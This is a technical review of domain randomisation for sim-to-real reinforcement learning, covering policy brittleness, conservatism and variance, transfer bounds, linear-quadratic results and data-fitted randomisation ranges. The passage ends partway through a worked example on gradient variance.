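# Domain randomisation against policy brittleness: its cost in caution and variance, and attempts to reduce that cost with regularisation and data augmentation

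## What domain randomisation is, and what can go wrong with it

Domain randomisation is a method for training a controller in simulation so that it still works elsewhere. The designer trains the controller in many variants of the simulated environment, which differ in friction, mass, lighting, background colour or other properties the designer can alter. If the variants differ enough, the real world may amount to one more variant. The method is used mainly in robotics, where simulators provide experience faster, more cheaply and more safely than real machines, but every simulator models some of the physics incorrectly.

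Domain randomisation is older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to sensors and motors during learning and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. The method became popular after 2017, when, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), drones, robot arms and robot hands trained in randomised simulation began to work. Some people criticise it for producing policies that are overcautious, "high-variance" or slow to train. These are different complaints, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

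### Training by trial and error

These controllers mostly come from reinforcement learning. A policy, usually a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, maps an observation of the environment (such as joint angles or a camera image) to an action (such as motor torques). The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to a fall, a success or a time limit. The return is the total reward over the episode, often discounted so that a reward $t$ steps in is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1.

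The algorithm learns without being given the correct actions. It runs a batch of episodes and uses them to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ would raise the expected return. It then takes a step in that direction and repeats the process. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular version that also limits how far each step can move the policy.

This loop rewards a policy only for working in the simulation where it is trained, and the policy can even benefit from the simulator's errors. Muratore and colleagues give the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate, so the trained policy may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

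### Brittleness

A brittle policy loses much of its return when the environment changes slightly. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) ran one of the early controlled tests of this problem in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built three versions of each of six standard simulated tasks. The fixed version kept the physical parameters at their defaults. The random version drew every parameter uniformly from an interval around its default at each reset, and the extreme version drew from the intervals on either side of the random version's interval. They trained for 15,000 episodes, tested on 1,000, and measured the share of test episodes that met a simple goal, such as walking 20 metres. They ran the whole procedure five times, including the search over training settings.

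These are the mean success rates for PPO with an ordinary feed-forward network, in per cent:

| Task | Trained and tested on fixed | Trained and tested on random | "Extrapolation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 78 | 71 | 48 |

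The last column is the geometric mean of three success rates: fixed-trained policies on the random version, fixed-trained policies on the extreme version, and random-trained policies on the extreme version. It therefore combines the brittleness of fixed-trained policies with the limits of randomised training. Some of the drop also comes from the parameter ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that a PPO policy trained on the fixed version would struggle at the corners of the random range and fail completely at the far corners of the extreme one.

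The direction of the result still holds despite this. Policies trained on the fixed version usually did much worse on the random version and worse again on the extreme one, while plain training on the random version was mostly enough to handle more variation of the same kind. But a wider range is not always harder. MountainCar shows the opposite pattern because its extreme range contains many settings with a powerful engine, which make the hill easy to climb.

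The same failure still occurs on hardware. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained a policy without any randomisation or noise. In a simulator that also had neither, it survived about as often as its randomised counterpart. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation or noise vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

### Averaging over environments

Write $\xi$ for the list of parameters that fixes one domain, and $J(\theta,\xi)$ for the expected return of the policy with weights $\theta$ in that domain. Ordinary training maximises $J(\theta,\xi_0)$ for a single nominal setting $\xi_0$. Domain randomisation picks a distribution $p(\xi)$ and maximises the average:

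$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big],\qquad J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r_\xi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r_\xi$ is the reward function. The outer expectation is the only new part, and it means that one set of weights has to work for every $\xi$. The weights that do best on average may not be the best for any single domain. The distribution $p(\xi)$ is also the designer's guess, and the real robot may fall outside the range it covers.

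The uniform version of the method, as Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) set it out in *Active Domain Randomization*, goes like this:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, and a lower and an upper bound for each.
2. Start with an untrained policy.
3. At the start of an episode, draw each parameter uniformly from its range.
4. Build the simulated environment that has those values.
5. Run the policy in it for one episode and record what happens.
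6. Update the policy with one or more gradient steps on the recorded data.
7. Go back to step 3 until the training budget runs out.

(Mehta and colleagues' own proposal, active domain randomisation, replaces step 3 with a learned choice of domains.)

Drawing the parameters once per episode is a convention, and Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. There are strong practical reasons for it, however. Redrawing the parameters at every time step would make the returns far noisier, and it can cause unphysical motion. For example, if the cubes in a simulated stack change size while their positions stay fixed, they lose contact or overlap, and the stack starts to move.

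The choice of ranges matters more. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual view that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and may make policies more conservative. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested something close to this with PPO and two other current algorithms on 18 simulated tasks. They compared no randomisation with four widths of randomisation. Body mass varied by 15% either way at the narrowest width, and from half to 1.8 times the default at the widest. They then tested the policies in 15 environments near the defaults and 15 further away.

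Near the defaults, narrow randomisation often did better than none, and widening the ranges could erase the gain. Further from the defaults, the wide ranges did not consistently do better than the narrow one, even though only they contained the test environments. On one task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, the narrow range did well on environments entirely outside it. So including the test environments in the training range does not guarantee good performance on them. Hamed and colleagues used the best run among their training seeds for these comparisons, so the results show what each width can achieve in a good run.

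### Changing how things look and changing how they move

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) separates two uses of domain randomisation that call for different remedies. Visual randomisation changes only appearance, such as the colour of the background, the texture of a table or the lighting. The right action stays the same, so a good policy should ignore the change. Dynamics randomisation changes the physics, which may change the right action, as when a heavier puck needs a harder push.

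If the altered images still show everything that matters, a perfect policy loses nothing under visual randomisation, so any loss must come from training that went wrong or a network that was too small. Under dynamics randomisation, some loss may be unavoidable because the policy usually cannot observe the puck's mass directly. If the policy has a memory, it can infer the mass from how the puck has moved so far, or it can use one push that is tolerable for every mass in the range.

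The available remedies also depend on which property is randomised. Penalising a policy for reacting to background colour is harmless in principle, but the policy should react to mass, so penalising that would discourage correct behaviour.

### Four complaints that share two words

"High variance" can mean at least three things in this literature, and "conservative" is a fourth.

Domain randomisation can increase gradient variance, which affects the training process. The algorithm estimates its gradient from a limited number of episodes, and the estimate gets noisier when those episodes come from domains that require different changes to the weights. Training may then be slow or stall.

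Across-domain variance is how much $J(\theta,\xi)$ varies with $\xi$ for a single trained policy, with $\theta$ held fixed. Slaoui and colleagues trained a pole-balancing policy on randomised background colours and found that it scored well on some colours and badly on others, though colour has no bearing on the task.

Across-seed variance is a property of the training procedure. It measures how much results differ when the same training is repeated with different random seeds. Randomisation can accompany lower variance: in most of the cases Packer and colleagues examined, training looked steadier in the random and extreme versions of the environment. On CartPole, policies trained on the extreme version had the narrowest spread across runs towards the end of training.

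Conservatism is a shortfall in ordinary conditions, which a policy accepts in exchange for fewer disasters in difficult ones. At the nominal setting $\xi_0$ its size is

$$\max_{\theta'} J(\theta',\xi_0)-J(\theta,\xi_0),$$

so far as the shortfall comes from that exchange and not from poor training. Packer and colleagues have an early example. Their simulated cheetahs that trained on more extreme physics developed a shorter, stiffer, twitching stride, which was slower but seemed to protect them against falls that a longer stride would have caused.

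The claim that domain randomisation yields "suboptimal, high-variance policies" goes back at least to Mehta and colleagues, but it has been used to refer to different kinds of variance. Their simulated results pool five training seeds with five random resets each, giving 25 trials per point, and plot one standard deviation. On a single held-out test environment, that band combines differences between training runs with chance variation within episodes, and cannot show variation across domains. They attribute the problem to the training process, in which a random mix of hard and easy environments makes the policy learn and unlearn good behaviour. Slaoui and colleagues then cite the work as evidence of high variance "over different randomizations", which is variance across domains. All of these effects may well be real, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

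A more conservative policy can even have lower variance across domains. Suppose a robot faces three equally likely floors: dry, dusty and icy. A fast walking policy earns returns of 100, 100 and −60, while a shuffling policy earns 60, 60 and 55. The shuffling policy looks much better on standard deviation across the floors, at about 2 against 75. But it earns 40 points less on the dry and dusty floors, which may be the only ones the robot ever walks on. It also has the higher average return, 58 against 47, so an objective that simply averages returns favours it even without any explicit aversion to risk. A single average hides these differences, which is a good reason to also report results for separate groups of conditions, as *Physical AI* (2026) advises.

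A low score in ordinary conditions does not prove caution either. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) lists two separate effects of overly broad randomisation: it can bias learning towards risk-averse behaviour, and it can slow training or lower the level at which training settles. From the outside they look alike. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.201 m/s with the chosen ranges, 0.265 with wider ones and 0.345 with narrower ones. The paper attributes the harm from excessive width to conservative behaviour. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the wide ranges had simply made the problem harder to learn. Telling the two apart takes something extra, such as longer training or a look at the gait itself. (In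 this case the narrow ranges did the most damage, which the complaints about width tend to leave out.)

### Regularisation and data augmentation

Regularisation means adding a penalty or constraint to training that steers the network towards solutions likely to generalise. Two standard forms from supervised learning are L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Farebrother and colleagues with finding that both can help game-playing agents learn more general features. Slaoui and colleagues target brittleness more directly by training in one environment and penalising the network when its internal representation of a scene changes with the scene's colours. Muratore and colleagues point out that domain randomisation can itself count as regularisation,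 since it discourages overfitting to any one simulator. The narrower sense of an added penalty or constraint is more useful when deciding what to add to randomisation or use in its place.

Data augmentation alters observations after they are recorded, for instance by cropping or recolouring an image. It takes little compute because it does not require running a different environment. It is well suited to changes in appearance but poorly suited to changes in physics, because making a box look heavier in a recording does not show how a heavier box would have moved.

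### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show that a cost must arise, or cannot arise, under stated assumptions, but not whether a given robot meets those assumptions. Controlled simulation experiments can change one thing at a time and compare the result with the best policy for each domain, so they are the best way to separate the four complaints. Their weakness is that the "unseen" environment is usually the same simulator with different parameter values. Benchmarks run many methods through the same tests, so they are better for ranking remedies than for explaining why one works.

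The sim-to-real gap is the return that a simulation-trained policy loses compared with the best policy for the real world. Only tests on real robots measure it, and even then the best real-world policy is generally unknown and trials are expensive. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers. In 145 of the papers, the comparison isolated the thing being transferred, but only 15 of those also reported any measure of spread, and they found no independent replication that met their definition. Their collection is curated and covers much more than domain randomisation, so these figures are not rates for this field. Still, a claim about variance is hard to check when papers do not report spread. The newest evidence, from work such as *AgentRobustBench* (2026), concerns language-model agents that use software tools, where the tools' outputs take the place of physics.

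## Theory: when randomised training transfers, and why it can make policies cautious

Even with unlimited simulation and an algorithm that always finds the best possible policy, a policy trained on many versions of an environment can still earn less reward than one built for the real version alone, because it does not know which version it is in. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out how large this shortfall can be. Their results help explain why randomisation can transfer without any real data and why it can make policies cautious.

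### The simulator as a set of possible environments

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of $M$ environments that share the same states, actions and rewards but have different physics. One of the $M$ is the real world, and the designer does not know which. An episode lasts $H$ steps (the horizon), and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so no policy's total reward can fall more than $H$ below the best possible.

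Each training episode uses one of the $M$ environments, all equally likely, and the policy cannot see which. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}V_i^{\pi}$$

Here $V_i^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$. The maximum is over history-dependent policies, whose actions can depend on every observation and action since the episode began. In practice this means a network with memory, such as a recurrent network.

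The aim is to bound the sim-to-real gap, which in this notation is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathrm{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{real}},$$

where the star marks the best policy for the real environment. Since training is perfect by assumption, all of $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})$ comes from not knowing the physics in advance.

### How fast the loss grows

The bounds assume that the physics makes mistakes recoverable, meaning that for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second within $D$ steps on average.

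The easiest case is when the environments are distinguishable. For every pair of environments there must be at least one state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by at least $\delta$ (adding up the absolute differences over all next states). With $S$ states, the gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{D\,M^{3}\,\log(MH)\,\log^{2}(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^{4}}.$$

This bound grows very slowly with the horizon, as $\log^3 H$. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the proof to reduce this to $\log H$. Under either bound, the policy loses a nearly fixed amount of performance while identifying its environment, and almost nothing after that.

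If some environments are too similar to tell apart, the bound becomes

$$D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}.$$

The total loss now grows roughly as $\sqrt H$, so the loss per step still shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. This holds even if the policy never works out which environment it is in, because confusing two environments adds little loss per step if they behave almost identically.

No policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than $\sqrt H$. Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy, with or without randomised training, there is a set of $M$ environments and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, provided that $M\ge 100$ and some mild conditions on the other quantities hold. The hard cases resemble a row of slot machines in which one pays slightly more often than the rest, so finding it takes many pulls. The upper and lower bounds match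 in $H$ but not in $M$. The upper bound grows as $M^{3/2}$ and the lower bound as $M^{1/2}$, so it is still open how fast the gap must grow with the number of environments.

These results concern rates, and we can infer little from them about any particular robot. With 100 environments, $D=10$, and the unstated constant in the $\sqrt H$ bound set to 1, the bound drops below the trivial value $H$ only after about 2.6 billion steps, which is more than a year and a half of continuous operation at 50 steps a second. The true gap may be far smaller, but the theorem does not show that it is.

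Real parameters such as friction usually come from a continuous range, so there are infinitely many environments and the chance of sampling exactly the real one is zero. The guarantee then needs a smoothness condition: the trained policy must earn similar returns in environments close to the real one. Let $\nu_\epsilon$ be the probability of sampling an environment within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. The gap is at most of order

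$$\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\,\log(H\mathcal N)}}{\nu_\epsilon}+L\epsilon,$$

where $d$ and $\mathcal N$ measure how complicated the set of environments is, and $L$ is how fast the policy's return changes with distance.

The first term of the bound is divided by $\nu_\epsilon$, the probability of sampling near the real robot, so widening the randomisation ranges can quickly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a designer randomises ten parameters uniformly and, to be safe, doubles the width of every range. If the real robot was well inside the old ranges, this probability falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, and the first term rises by the same factor. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that the actual gap gets 1,000 times worse.

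### The proof, and the room it leaves for caution

All that is known about $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is that it has the highest average return. Chen and colleagues therefore construct another policy whose behaviour they know, and compare the two.

For distinguishable environments, the constructed policy works by elimination:

1. Take two of the remaining candidate environments.
2. Find the state and action where their predictions differ most.
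3. Go there and try the action repeatedly, recording what happens.
4. Discard the candidate that explains the record less well.
5. Repeat until one candidate is left, then follow the best policy for it.

When environments can be nearly identical, elimination by testing may never finish. The alternative is an optimistic policy, which acts optimally for the candidate environment with the highest achievable average reward. If that candidate's predictions are accurate, little reward is lost, because its predicted average reward is at least as high as the best achievable in the real environment. If they are not, the policy discards the candidate and moves to the one with the next highest reward.

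Suppose the constructed policy loses at most $C$ in every environment. Its average loss is then at most $C$. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the best average return, its average loss is also at most $C$. Its losses over all $M$ environments therefore add up to at most $MC$. Because no single loss can be negative, its loss in the real environment is at most $MC$.

Caution can enter at the last step. The argument limits the sum of the losses but not how they are distributed, so nearly all of the loss could occur in the real environment. *SPiDR* (2025) makes the related point that a policy that meets a safety constraint on average over randomised domains is not guaranteed to meet it in the real one.

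Both constructed policies also depend on memory. A policy that responds only to the current state cannot remember what it has ruled out, and Chen and colleagues note that without memory the loss can be proportional to $H$ in the worst case. Randomisation is also necessary, because without it the policy never trains on most of the environments it might meet.

### When even a perfect policy with memory fails

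Chen and colleagues give two examples where the gap is of order $H$, about as bad as it can be.

In the first, the policy begins by choosing one of $M$ actions. In environment $i$, only action $i$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Every other action leads to a state that gives no reward and that the policy cannot leave. The policy cannot identify the environment before it chooses, so it has to guess, and it is wrong with probability $1-1/M$. Memory does not help because the policy gets evidence about the environment only after the choice. This is why the bounds require mistakes to be recoverable.

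In the other example, the policy fails even though every mistake is recoverable. The agent chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of $1/2$ in every environment, while the risky action gives 1 in one environment and less than $1/4$ in all the others. With $M=4H+5$ environments, the policy that does best on average never tries the risky action.

A single try loses more than $1/4$ in each of the $4H+4$ ordinary environments, for a total of more than $H+1$. In the one exceptional environment, the policy could gain at most $H/2$ over the whole episode. Testing therefore lowers the total return across environments, even if one try would settle the question for certain. If the real environment is the exceptional one, the policy loses $H/2$ because it never tests.

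The policy in this example is cautious even though it is perfectly trained and has memory, because its training includes many environments in which boldness brings no benefit. The designer may have added these environments only for safety, without believing that any of them was likely.

### A worked example: speed and grip

In a smaller example, a robot chooses a speed $v$ on a floor with grip $g$. If $v \le g$, its return is $v$. Otherwise it crashes and its return is −10. The grip is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The policy has no memory and cannot see the grip, so it must pick one speed for all three floors.

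| Speed | Return at grip 1 | Return at grip 2 | Return at grip 3 | Average if a crash costs 10 | Average if a crash costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | crash | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.17 |
| 3 | crash | crash | 3 | −5.67 | 0.67 |

(Speeds in between do no better, since a speed of 1.5 crashes on the same floor as 2 and earns less on the others.)

The best choice is speed 1. A robot that knew the grip would match its speed to it and average 2, so not knowing the grip loses 1 on average. The loss is 0 at grip 1, 1 at grip 2, and 2 at grip 3. Someone who tested the policy only at grip 3 would see the robot moving at a third of its maximum safe speed. The large crash penalty is enough to cause this caution, even when nothing goes wrong in training.

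Now reduce the crash cost to 0.5. Speed 2 becomes the best choice, with returns of −0.5, 2 and 2. This policy is bolder, and it is also uneven across floors. The switch happens when the crash cost falls below 1. So the same ranges and the same objective can produce either an overcautious policy or one with high across-domain variance, and what decides between them is a number in the reward function. (Training for the worst grip would choose speed 1 in both cases.)

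Memory changes the best policy if the robot can act more than once. Suppose an episode lasts $H$ steps on the same floor, the robot chooses a new speed at each step, and a crash carries a penalty of 10 but does no lasting damage. In a long episode, the best plan is to try speed 2 first. If the robot crashes, the grip must be 1, and it drives at speed 1 from then on. If it does not crash, it tries speed 3 and drops back to 2 if that fails.

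This plan earns $2H-8$ on average, while a robot that knows the grip earns $2H$ and one that always drives at speed 1 earns $H$. Over 100 steps, these come to 192, 200 and 100 respectively. Having to learn the grip loses the robot 8 however long the episode lasts, which is the pattern in the theorem for distinguishable environments.

But memory helps only if the episode is long enough. In five steps or fewer, testing a higher speed loses more reward than it can recover, so the best policy stays at speed 1. With six or more steps, the best policy tests speed 2, and with fourteen or more it also tests speed 3. If a crash instead ends the episode, even a policy with memory has a loss proportional to $H$ on at least one floor. It can stay at speed 1 and give up $H$ or more on the better floors, or go faster and risk losing the rest of the episode on the worst one.

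The other way to reduce caution is to narrow the range. If a measurement rules out grip 1, the memoryless policy picks speed 2, never crashes on the remaining floors, and loses only 0.5 on average compared with choosing the best speed for each floor's grip. Widening the range increases caution. If a fourth floor with grip 0.5 is added, as likely as the others, the best speed falls to 0.5 on every floor.

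Narrowing the range helps only if the narrower range still contains the real value. If the real floor has grip 1, the policy trained on grips 2 and 3 crashes. The theory therefore favours ranges as narrow as the evidence allows.

### Linear-quadratic control: what randomisation costs as data accumulates

There is a classic control problem in which the mathematics can answer this more precisely. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise:

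$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

The controller must keep a quadratic cost low, which penalises large states and large inputs, both of which are continuous, as on most robots. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the designer does not know the matrices $A$ and $B$. The designer runs $N$ experiments on the real system with random inputs and estimates the matrices by least squares. The data also give a confidence region, an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true values with high probability.

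There are then three ways to design the controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth. Robust control minimises the worst shortfall in the confidence region. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a distribution of systems, here uniform over the same region.

Fujinami and colleagues compare the methods on two quantities. The excess cost is how much worse the controller does on the real system than the best possible controller. The burn-in is how much data the designer needs before the bound on excess cost applies. Leaving out constants and terms that the methods share, they are:

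| Method | Excess cost with plenty of data | Proved burn-in grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\frac1N\operatorname{tr}(GF^{-1})$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ |
| Domain randomisation | $\frac1N\operatorname{tr}(GF^{-1})$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{11}\max(\lVert B\rVert,1)^{16}$ |
| Robust control | $\frac1N\,d_\theta\lVert GF^{-1}\rVert$ | $\max(\lVert P\rVert^{4},1/r^{2})$ |

$G$ measures how much the cost rises with errors in the parameters, and $F$ measures how much information each experiment provides about them. $P$ comes from the equation for the optimal controller and is large when the system is hard to control. $d_\theta$ is the number of unknown parameters, and $r$ is the size of error that a single controller can tolerate.

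All three excess costs shrink as $1/N$. Certainty equivalence and domain randomisation reach the best rate that any method can achieve, up to a constant. The bound for robust control is never smaller than theirs, and it can be $d_\theta$ times larger if errors in one direction matter far more than errors in the others. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that planning for the worst case really does cause this gap, but they have not proved a lower bound.

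So the caution that averaging causes need not permanently reduce performance, provided that the ranges shrink as data come in. For any distribution centred on the estimate, the bound on excess cost includes the term $2\operatorname{tr}(VG)$, where $V$ is the covariance of the distribution. If the designer keeps the ranges fixed, this term stays the same however many experiments they run. With a uniform distribution over the confidence region, it shrinks as $1/N$, like the other terms in the bound.

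With little data, a controller designed for a single estimate can fail to stabilise the true system. Fujinami and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the true system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, so the state grows unless a controller intervenes. A designer who relies on an estimate of 1.01 will choose a feedback gain of −0.0424, which only reduces the true multiplier to about 1.008, so the state still grows. A more cautious controller, designed for every value between 0.3 and 1.8, brings the multiplier below 0.97 throughout that range and therefore stabilises the true system.

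Randomisation gave the same protection in tests. On a three-dimensional system, over 500 random seeds, both domain randomisation and robust control stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation then improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, it again beat certainty equivalence when data were scarce.

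But the theory does not support this part, because the proved burn-in for domain randomisation is worse than the one for certainty equivalence, as the table shows. A controller that does very badly near the true system can still have a low average cost if it does well elsewhere. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule this out, and the same obstacle appeared in Chen and colleagues' proof. Fujinami and colleagues' burn-in conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a better proof may close the difference.

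### Fitting the ranges to logged data

Robots and simulators are rarely linear, but the same idea carries over: use data from the real system to decide what to randomise. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that needs only recorded data, with no new trials during training. The record consists of $N$ transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The designer fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, by maximising the likelihood of the record:

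$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

$P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters $\xi$ produces the recorded next state. The policy then trains on environments drawn from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that $\mu$ converges to the true parameters and $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero as the record grows. The basic theorem gives convergence in probability, meaning that large errors become increasingly unlikely. If the log-likelihood also changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, convergence is almost sure, meaning that with probability one the estimate eventually gets close to the truth and stays there.

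The benefit for transfer follows from the averaging argument above. Under uniform randomisation, the real environment has weight $1/M$, so the loss there can be as large as $MC$. If the fitted distribution gives it weight $\alpha$, the same argument limits the loss to $C/\alpha$. With enough data, $\alpha$ exceeds one half, and the bound improves by a factor of order $M$.

The penalty for failure affects how much certainty the fit must provide before the policy's behaviour changes. In the speed-and-grip example, with grip 1 ruled out and a crash penalty of 10, the policy moves from speed 2 to speed 3 only once the probability of grip 3 exceeds $12/13$, or about 92%.

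The theorem needs several assumptions, and Fickinger and colleagues examine in unusual detail what happens when those assumptions fail. The most important one is that the record contains situations that reveal the parameters. If a robot has only driven slowly, its data may not distinguish grip 2 from grip 3. In that case the fit converges to a set of distributions that explain the record equally well, and more data of the same kind will not narrow that set. The theorem also does not establish how many transitions are enough.

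With unlimited data, the fitted distribution collapses to a single simulator, leaving nothing to randomise. With finite data, collapsing too early would leave the policy exposed to estimation errors. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also propose a version that adds a reward for keeping some spread in the distribution. In a simulated lifting task, it gave a lower estimation error than the method they started from.

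Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, used a pendulum task to compare measuring physical parameters with randomising them. A simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real robot. They varied how many rollouts they used to estimate these two parameters and how widely they randomised around the estimate, then trained a policy for 75,000 steps in each setting, with ten seeds.

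With no measurements and no randomisation, the mean return on the hidden system was −771 (closer to zero is better). Ten rollouts raised it to −344, and fifty only to −337. Once there was any real data, training on the estimate alone beat every width of randomisation tested. A policy trained over the full plausible range, which included the true system, scored −749, barely better than having no data.

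This fits the theory, in which a range can contain the real system and still give it too little weight. Rizvi and Tomar explain the result by saying that one policy for the whole range is mediocre on any specific system. They also acknowledge that the wide range may have needed more than 75,000 steps, so the result does not separate the effect of caution from that of too little training. The conditions also favoured measurement, because there were only two unknowns and the simulator could match the target exactly. Without data, randomisation did help when they moved the true values further from the initial guess.

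### What deep reinforcement learning does differently

Practice departs most from the theory in training. Chen and colleagues assume an algorithm that finds the policy with the best average performance across the randomised environments. Deep reinforcement learning takes noisy gradient steps with a finite network and limited training, and it may stop far from that policy. Even for linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues have no proof that their gradient method for domain randomisation converges. The bounds describe the performance lost by not knowing the environment, and any loss from imperfect training would add to that.

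Many deep policies also lack memory. For instance, the feed-forward networks behind Packer and colleagues' success rates respond only to their current observation. The memoryless version of the speed-and-grip example describes such policies better, and the reassuring bounds do not apply to them. Adding a recurrent network makes it possible for a policy to identify the environment, but training may not find a policy that does so.

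Recoverability does not hold for much hardware. A robot arm can usually return to an earlier position, which is the sort of case Chen and colleagues have in mind, but a walking robot that falls may not get up. In Xu and Tran's *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), an early controller broke a plastic wheel on the cart in about two seconds, and memory cannot help a policy recover from damage like that.

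Xu and Tran also object that every bound they know of on the gap under domain randomisation requires a finite set of actions, while motor voltages are continuous. Chen and colleagues' bounds do have this restriction. Fujinami and colleagues' result does not, but it applies only to linear systems.

The assumption that matters most in practice may be that the real world is one of the simulated environments. Real robots have backlash, delays and contact forces that no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces. Fickinger and colleagues give a bound for this case, with an added penalty proportional to $H^2\Delta$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the real and the fitted probabilities of the next state. With 1,000 steps and a $\Delta$ of 0.001, $H^2\Delta$ is 1,000, the most that any policy could lose. Fujinami and colleagues regard robustness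 to this kind of mismatch as a key reason for domain randomisation's success on robots, and they leave a theory of this robustness as an open problem.

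## Theory: how randomisation adds noise to the learning signal

Gradient variance is one reason training may fail to reach the policy with the best average return. How much harm it does depends on whether the domains differ only in how much return is available, or also in which actions work best.

### The gradient estimate and its baseline

Consider a single decision. The policy sees a state $s$, picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, and collects return $R$. The gradient estimate from this one sample is

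$$\hat g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,(R-b).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is called the score. It is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The number $b$ is the baseline. If the return is above the baseline, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is below, less likely. (An episode with many decisions adds up one such term for each, counting only the reward that comes after the decision.)

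Without a baseline, an action that earned 9.5 looks good even if the alternative would have earned 10.5. The usual baseline is the expected return from the current state, which a second network, the critic, learns to predict.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

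$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;=\;b\,\nabla_\theta 1\;=\;0.$$

So the baseline can use information that the policy never receives, such as the domain $\xi$, which the simulator draws before the policy takes its first action.

### Noise within domains and disagreement between them

Suppose that each gradient estimate comes from one episode in a randomly drawn domain. The law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

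$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat g\mid\xi)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_{\xi}\big(\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\xi)\big).$$

(For a gradient with many components, the variance here means the sum over components.)

The within-domain part, $\mathbb E_{\xi}[\operatorname{Var}(\hat g\mid\xi)]$, is the noise that would remain if the domain were fixed. It comes from randomness in the policy's actions and their outcomes. The between-domain part, $\operatorname{Var}_{\xi}(\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\xi))$, measures how much the true gradient varies across domains.

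A baseline $b(s,\xi)$ that depends on state and domain can reduce the within-domain part of the gradient variance, often by a lot, but it cannot change the between-domain part because it leaves each domain's expected gradient unchanged.

A small example shows the sizes involved. A policy picks between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the score is +0.5 for one action and −0.5 for the other. Domains A and B are equally likely. The action with the positive score is better by 1 in both, but domain A is generous and domain B is harsh:

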